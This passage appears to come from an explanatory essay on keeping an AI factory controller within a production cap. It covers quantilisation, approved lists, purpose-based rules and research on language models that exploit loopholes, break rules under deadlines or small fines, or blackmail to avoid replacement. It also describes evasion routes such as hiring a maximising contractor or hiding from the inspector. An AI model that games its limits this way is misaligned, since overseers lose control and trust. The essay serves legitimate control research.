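Neither design covers a producer outside the system. DEA can withhold quota from a registered manufacturer, but makers of illegal fentanyl never apply for one. Hardware metering cannot stop a factory from making a rival chip with no lock. At the pump plant, an unregistered workshop could buy ordinary castings and bearings without appearing in the overseer's records.

New products are a second gap, because a drug needs a quota only once it is on the controlled list. The opioid 7-hydroxymitragynine, or 7-OH, occurs at low levels in the plant kratom. KIVI's *DEA moves to temporarily ban synthetic 7-OH products nationwide* reports that petrol stations and convenience stores were selling concentrated synthetic versions, in forms including gummies and tablets, before the DEA announced in July 2026 that it planned to control them. The DEA placed three related opioids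 on Schedule I on 26 August, but had still not issued an order for 7-OH itself when the government later revised its plans, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of Justice Announces Updates to Emergency Scheduling Actions for 7-OH* (2026).

The revised definition would cover any solid product with more than 1 milligram of 7-OH per gram, as well as any product with less than 100 times as much mitragynine, kratom's main natural compound, as 7-OH. A seller could get under the first threshold by adding filler, but filler does not change the ratio between the two compounds. The definition treats one of the related opioids the same way, but a newly invented opioid would still need its own order.

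A change in the law can also take an existing product out of the count. In April 2026 the Attorney General moved some medical marijuana products to Schedule III, which the quotas for Schedules I and II do not cover. *The 800-Pound Gorilla in the Room* (2026), a press release from MMJ International Holdings, which has an interest in the outcome, reports that DEA is preparing separate quotas for these products because an international treaty requires controls on production. DEA had not published any figures by mid-November.

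The third gap is that these controls do not limit capacity. A drug quota limits how much a firm makes in a year and how much it keeps, but not how many reactors or tablet presses it owns, and a chip key does not restrict the size of the factory. Spare capacity has benefits, since manufacturers could not have made the missing injectables in 2020 without it. But if the pump plant's cap ended, or whoever controls the plant decided to ignore it, a second assembly hall would let the plant finish its stored sets in half the time, and no certificate or material balance would have limited the hall's construction.

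## Reducing the controller's motive to evade

Certificates, stock limits and chip keys make extra output harder to get, but they leave the controller with the same reasons to seek it. An overseer who can choose or redesign the controller could instead change what it gains from extra pumps, or which plans it is allowed to consider. This is mainly an option for a company that caps its own plant.

### Capping the reward

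The simplest change is to stop rewarding the controller once it reaches the cap. Suppose it earns 100 for each of the first 1,000 pumps the plant sells in a month, in any form and from any source, and nothing for the rest. In a normal month, kits and outside orders would then only add costs.

The controller can still benefit from stockpiling, because it gains from making sure it reaches 1,000 pumps a month. If late castings cut output to 600 pumps in one month out of 20, the expected loss is 2,000 a month, so a store of 400 sets is worth keeping if it costs less than that. A spare assembly hall could be worth having for the same reason. Bostrom's infrastructure profusion is also possible if storage and land cost the controller nothing.

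A capped reward also leaves the controller indifferent among all the plans that earn the maximum, including some that defeat the cap. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises a related objection to agents that accept any good-enough plan, which is that one such plan is to build another agent that maximises. At the pump plant, the controller could hand its sales to a contractor who earns a fee on every pump. The controller would be confident of its 1,000, and the fee would give the contractor a reason to sell more.

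### Approved lists

Whitelisting means the controller may use only approved plans, suppliers and investments. Anything the overseer overlooks is then forbidden, whereas a list of forbidden options would allow it, so the overseer's ignorance reduces the plant's production instead of weakening the cap. The overseer also has less to describe, because the plant may need only a dozen suppliers, while thousands of firms might be able to make a pump.

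A list of approved actions blocks kits, outside pumps and new halls as long as it includes none of them. Entries need quantities, because the controller could stockpile parts under an entry that is just "make sets of parts". They also need to name the goods, or an approved foundry could start delivering whole pumps. Approved actions can also combine into something the overseer would have refused, such as a kit sold as separate spare parts.

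The overseer must also decide how closely a new plan has to resemble an approved one. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* discusses an AI that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat, not just something that looks like one, and proposes showing it several examples and having it stay close to them. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* extends this to plans. A controller of this kind might accept a second foundry as close enough to the first, but reject a pump maker. If it had to match past orders exactly, it could never replace a supplier that closed.

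The main drawback of whitelisting is slower adaptation. Even if finding a new supplier took only hours, as it did at Kaysun, approval might take two weeks. A pump plant with no spare parts would then lose about 500 pumps, worth 50,000. The overseer could approve backup suppliers in advance, but not a better product or process that nobody has thought of yet. Fast approval is also risky if the controller submits many requests, because a reviewer who wrongly accepts 1% of bad proposals would let through three out of 300 bad ones.

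### Quantilisation

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 workshop paper, lets the controller look for good plans without always taking the most profitable one. It needs a trusted probability distribution D over plans. D(a) might be how often experienced plant managers would choose plan a.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines the method formally. The controller ranks the plans by its own measure, such as profit, and keeps plans from the top down until their combined probability under D reaches q. It then picks one of these at random, with probability proportional to D. With q = 0.1, it chooses from the best tenth of what the managers would do. With q = 1, it imitates them, and as q approaches zero, it picks the best plan any of them might choose.

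The kept plans have a total probability of q under D. Their new probabilities must add up to 1, so the controller divides each by q:

new probability of plan a = D(a) / q if the controller keeps it, and 0 if not

A plan on the boundary may be kept only in part, which lowers its probability. For every plan, therefore:

new probability of plan a ≤ D(a) / q

Any outcome also becomes at most 1/q times as likely, because its probability is the sum of the probabilities of the plans that lead to it. Suppose managers would choose an evasive plan once in 10,000 decisions. With q = 0.1, the controller chooses one at most once in 1,000. It may well reach that limit, because evasive plans are profitable and rank near the top. At that rate, it would choose one evasive plan on average over 1,000 decisions, with a 63% chance of choosing at least one. A controller that always took the most profitable plan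 might evade the cap every time.

A smaller q adds little profit for the extra risk. If the profits from the managers' plans are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average is 50 for all plans, 95 for the best tenth and 99.5 for the best hundredth. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average profit by 4.5 but makes the evasive plan up to ten times as likely.

#### Where the guarantee weakens

The figure of one in 10,000 is doubtful, because managers often store parts, hire contractors and build halls for good reasons. If one in 20 of their plans included a large surplus, a controller with q = 0.1 could choose such a plan up to half the time. MIRI suggests that a quantiliser may avoid delegating to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under the trusted distribution, but factories routinely use contractors. Quantilisation therefore protects the cap better against routes that managers rarely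 take than against common ones.

Taylor also identified a weakness when decisions are repeated. Suppose managers build up a surplus in one month out of ten, independently of the month before. They would build one up in all 12 months of a year about once in a trillion years. A controller that ranks surpluses highest and applies q = 0.1 every month could do so every year. Applying q once to whole-year plans would avoid this, but the controller would have to fix its policy for the year in advance. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm that remains practical as the problem grows.

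Quantilising also requires a source for the distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a model on human decisions, but argues that quantilising it may add little, since stronger selection moves the results further from behaviour people trust. A reader replied that the aim is to be safer than a maximiser, not than the model of human behaviour. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examined the related and widely used method of penalising a model in training for straying from a predictive base model. They show that this constraint is unreliable for an advanced agent when the base model only predicts what a trusted person would do. Today's systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, though an experiment with a language model suggested that the result is relevant in practice.

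A simple approximation is to draw ten plans and keep the best, which also makes the evasive plan at most ten times as likely as in a single draw. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that stronger selection, such as drawing more plans, can improve the true result up to a threshold and then make it worse.

Carey tested quantilisers in three simple games where the score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a pinball game, an agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents that maximised the score exploited the difference in all three games, and quantilisers did better by the designer's standard. But only one quantiliser, in one game, did substantially better than plain imitation, and in the other two games quantilisers did somewhat worse. This suggests that a factory controller that copies careful managers may be simpler than a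 quantiliser and nearly as good.

### Learning from several patches

Stuart Armstrong proposed that an AI should treat the patches its designers add after each failure as examples and infer the general rule behind them. In his example, a cleaning robot rushes its work and breaks a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, it then breaks a blue one, and they keep adding bans for vases of other colors and designs. The general rule here is presumably not to break vases. The robot has to generalize anyway, since even the first patch must apply in every room and every light.

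He left open whether this would work for harder cases. An AI would need enough varied patches to derive restrictions nobody had listed, such as not imprisoning small children. It would also have to avoid learning to manipulate the people who wrote the patches instead.

One reader hoped that neural networks would help, because they tend to learn simple rules and "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases". Another replied that the wrong rule is sometimes simpler. For example, if people reward a machine by pressing a button, its experience may fit "get the button pressed" better than any account of what they wanted. Another commenter thought the vase example unrealistic, since a child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase does not go on to break other things. Arbital's article is less optimistic about machines, because a few labelled examples are unlikely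 to define a concept like "poisonous". People find the idea simple, but the set of molecules it covers is extremely complicated.

At the pump plant, the controller could infer several general rules from the bans on kits, outside orders and stockpiles. It might infer that it must not add to the supply of pumps, which would still let it build a hall that makes nothing yet. The rule might instead be that it must not prepare to exceed the cap, which would also forbid the hall. Or it might be that the controller must avoid anything the inspector can see, because each ban followed something the inspector noticed.

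An explanation can help determine which rule a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on the same examples of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. The first copy then favoured cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions. Armstrong has worked on the wider problem of extending a concept sensibly to new situations, which he discusses in episode 18 of the podcast *AXRP* (2022).

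### Rules about purpose

The overseer can also write the purpose into the rule. Tax law in several countries includes a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authorities disregard an arrangement that follows the wording of the law but defeats its purpose. Canada has had one since 1988. In *Deans Knight* (2023), its Supreme Court applied the rule to a company with large unused tax losses. The law cancels such losses when someone acquires control of the company, which normally means a majority of the votes. An investor had obtained much the same power by contract without a majority, and the court denied the tax benefit.

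The Canadian government lost an earlier case, *Canada Trustco* (2005), because it could not show that the arrangement defeated the purpose of the provisions involved. Rules of this kind therefore work only if a court can identify the purpose that was defeated. Their overall effect is hard to measure because schemes that advisers drop in response to them leave no record.

A similar rule for the pump plant might count any arrangement whose main purpose is to supply more pumps than the cap allows. It would cover kits and outside orders. Stockpiles and new halls would be harder to cover, because the controller could say they protect against late deliveries and breakdowns.

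The overseer could test such claims in a way that tax inspectors can't, by running the same planning program without the cap and comparing the plans. All four routes in the option table cost more than making pumps normally, so they should disappear from the plan when the program is allowed to make 3,000 pumps. The test could also mistake honest trade for evasion, since a plant busy making 3,000 pumps might stop selling repair kits. The test is less reliable for a language model, because its choices can change with the wording of the question.

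### Telling a model the reason

Language models can often recognise the purpose of a rule. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes a ban on shoes in a flat, meant to keep the floor clean. Someone who walks in wearing brand-new shoes breaks the wording of the ban but not its purpose. The paper reports that earlier studies using such cases found that models and people apply rules in very similar ways.

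A model that recognises the purpose may still not respect it. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible but also to comply with a user, who then asked for "some" of them. Llama 3.1 70B gave away just one object in 318 of 480 trials, although when asked separately it always answered that the user wanted more than one. In another test, where models acted as tax agents applying an ambiguous law, some tended to choose whichever reading gave the lower tax, and switched readings when the researchers swapped the rates. These models are now old, but their instructions resembled those of a capped controller that still has to maximise profit.

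Stating a rule more fully in the prompt also may not help. *Think Before You Act* (2026) recommends giving the reason for each rule, based on research on human compliance. In a poker experiment, *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that adding a decision rule to the prompt did not reliably make any of three models follow it more closely. One of them seemed to know the rule but have trouble applying it.

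Telling a model about penalties can even reduce its compliance. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing agents. A regulation required certified suppliers for purchases above $1,000, but the cheapest certified offer was $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one was $2,800. Most models always complied with a direct command that mentioned no penalty. When also told that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash complied 34% of the time, down from 100%. Its compliance returned to 100% when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. The model seems to have treated the small fine as a cost to weigh against the savings, rather than treating the rule as an obligation.

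Deadlines had a larger effect. When the regulation was worded neutrally and the penalty was weak, an urgent request cut compliance to 9% or less in all twelve models. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user wanted restored full compliance in only one model. Okamoto and colleagues recommend sending rushed requests to a person. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) also finds that safety instructions in prompts failed under pressure, and proposes separating decisions from signals such as deadlines. At the pump plant, this would mean hiding the order backlog from the program that checks a plan against the cap. The purchasing agents mentioned the regulation in 96% of the violations that researchers classified, which would help an inspector tell deliberate violations from oversights.

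#### Training on reasons

Training models on the reasons for their rules has produced better results than training on the rules alone. Li and colleagues trained models on one of three versions of a document, which gave five core rules alone, the rules with reasons, or the rules with detailed subrules. They then tested the models as company email agents that could harm people or leak data to avoid being replaced. Reasons and subrules both reduced misbehaviour. In one model, cases of reinterpreting the rules to justify harm, which is close to using a loophole, fell from 20% to 12% with subrules and to 2% with reasons.

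*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down an unethical shortcut reduced misbehaviour in similar tests from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics and values, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. However, training on the test scenarios can improve behaviour in those scenarios without improving it much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

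Both studies come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme and concern acts that most people would call wrong, such as blackmail. Selling a kit is ordinary business, so a model might not connect it with the values it has learned. None of these experiments involved a production cap. Training a controller on the cap's purpose could also help it work out which routes the overseer has missed.

### What the overseer still has to count

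A purchasing system can enforce part of an approved list by blocking payments to unlisted suppliers. It does not track how many parts the plant makes itself, so limiting those requires a stock count. A capped reward also requires reliable figures for kits and outside sales. Without them, the controller could earn its reward on 1,000 finished pumps and take payment for the rest elsewhere. A rule that judges arrangements by their purpose helps only after an inspector has found one.

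Quantilisation and training make a controller evade the cap less often, but the overseer still has to find the cases where it does. If one stray decision left the component lines running at full speed, an overseer who counted stock every month would find the surplus at about 2,000 sets, while one who counted every year might not find it until it reached 24,000.
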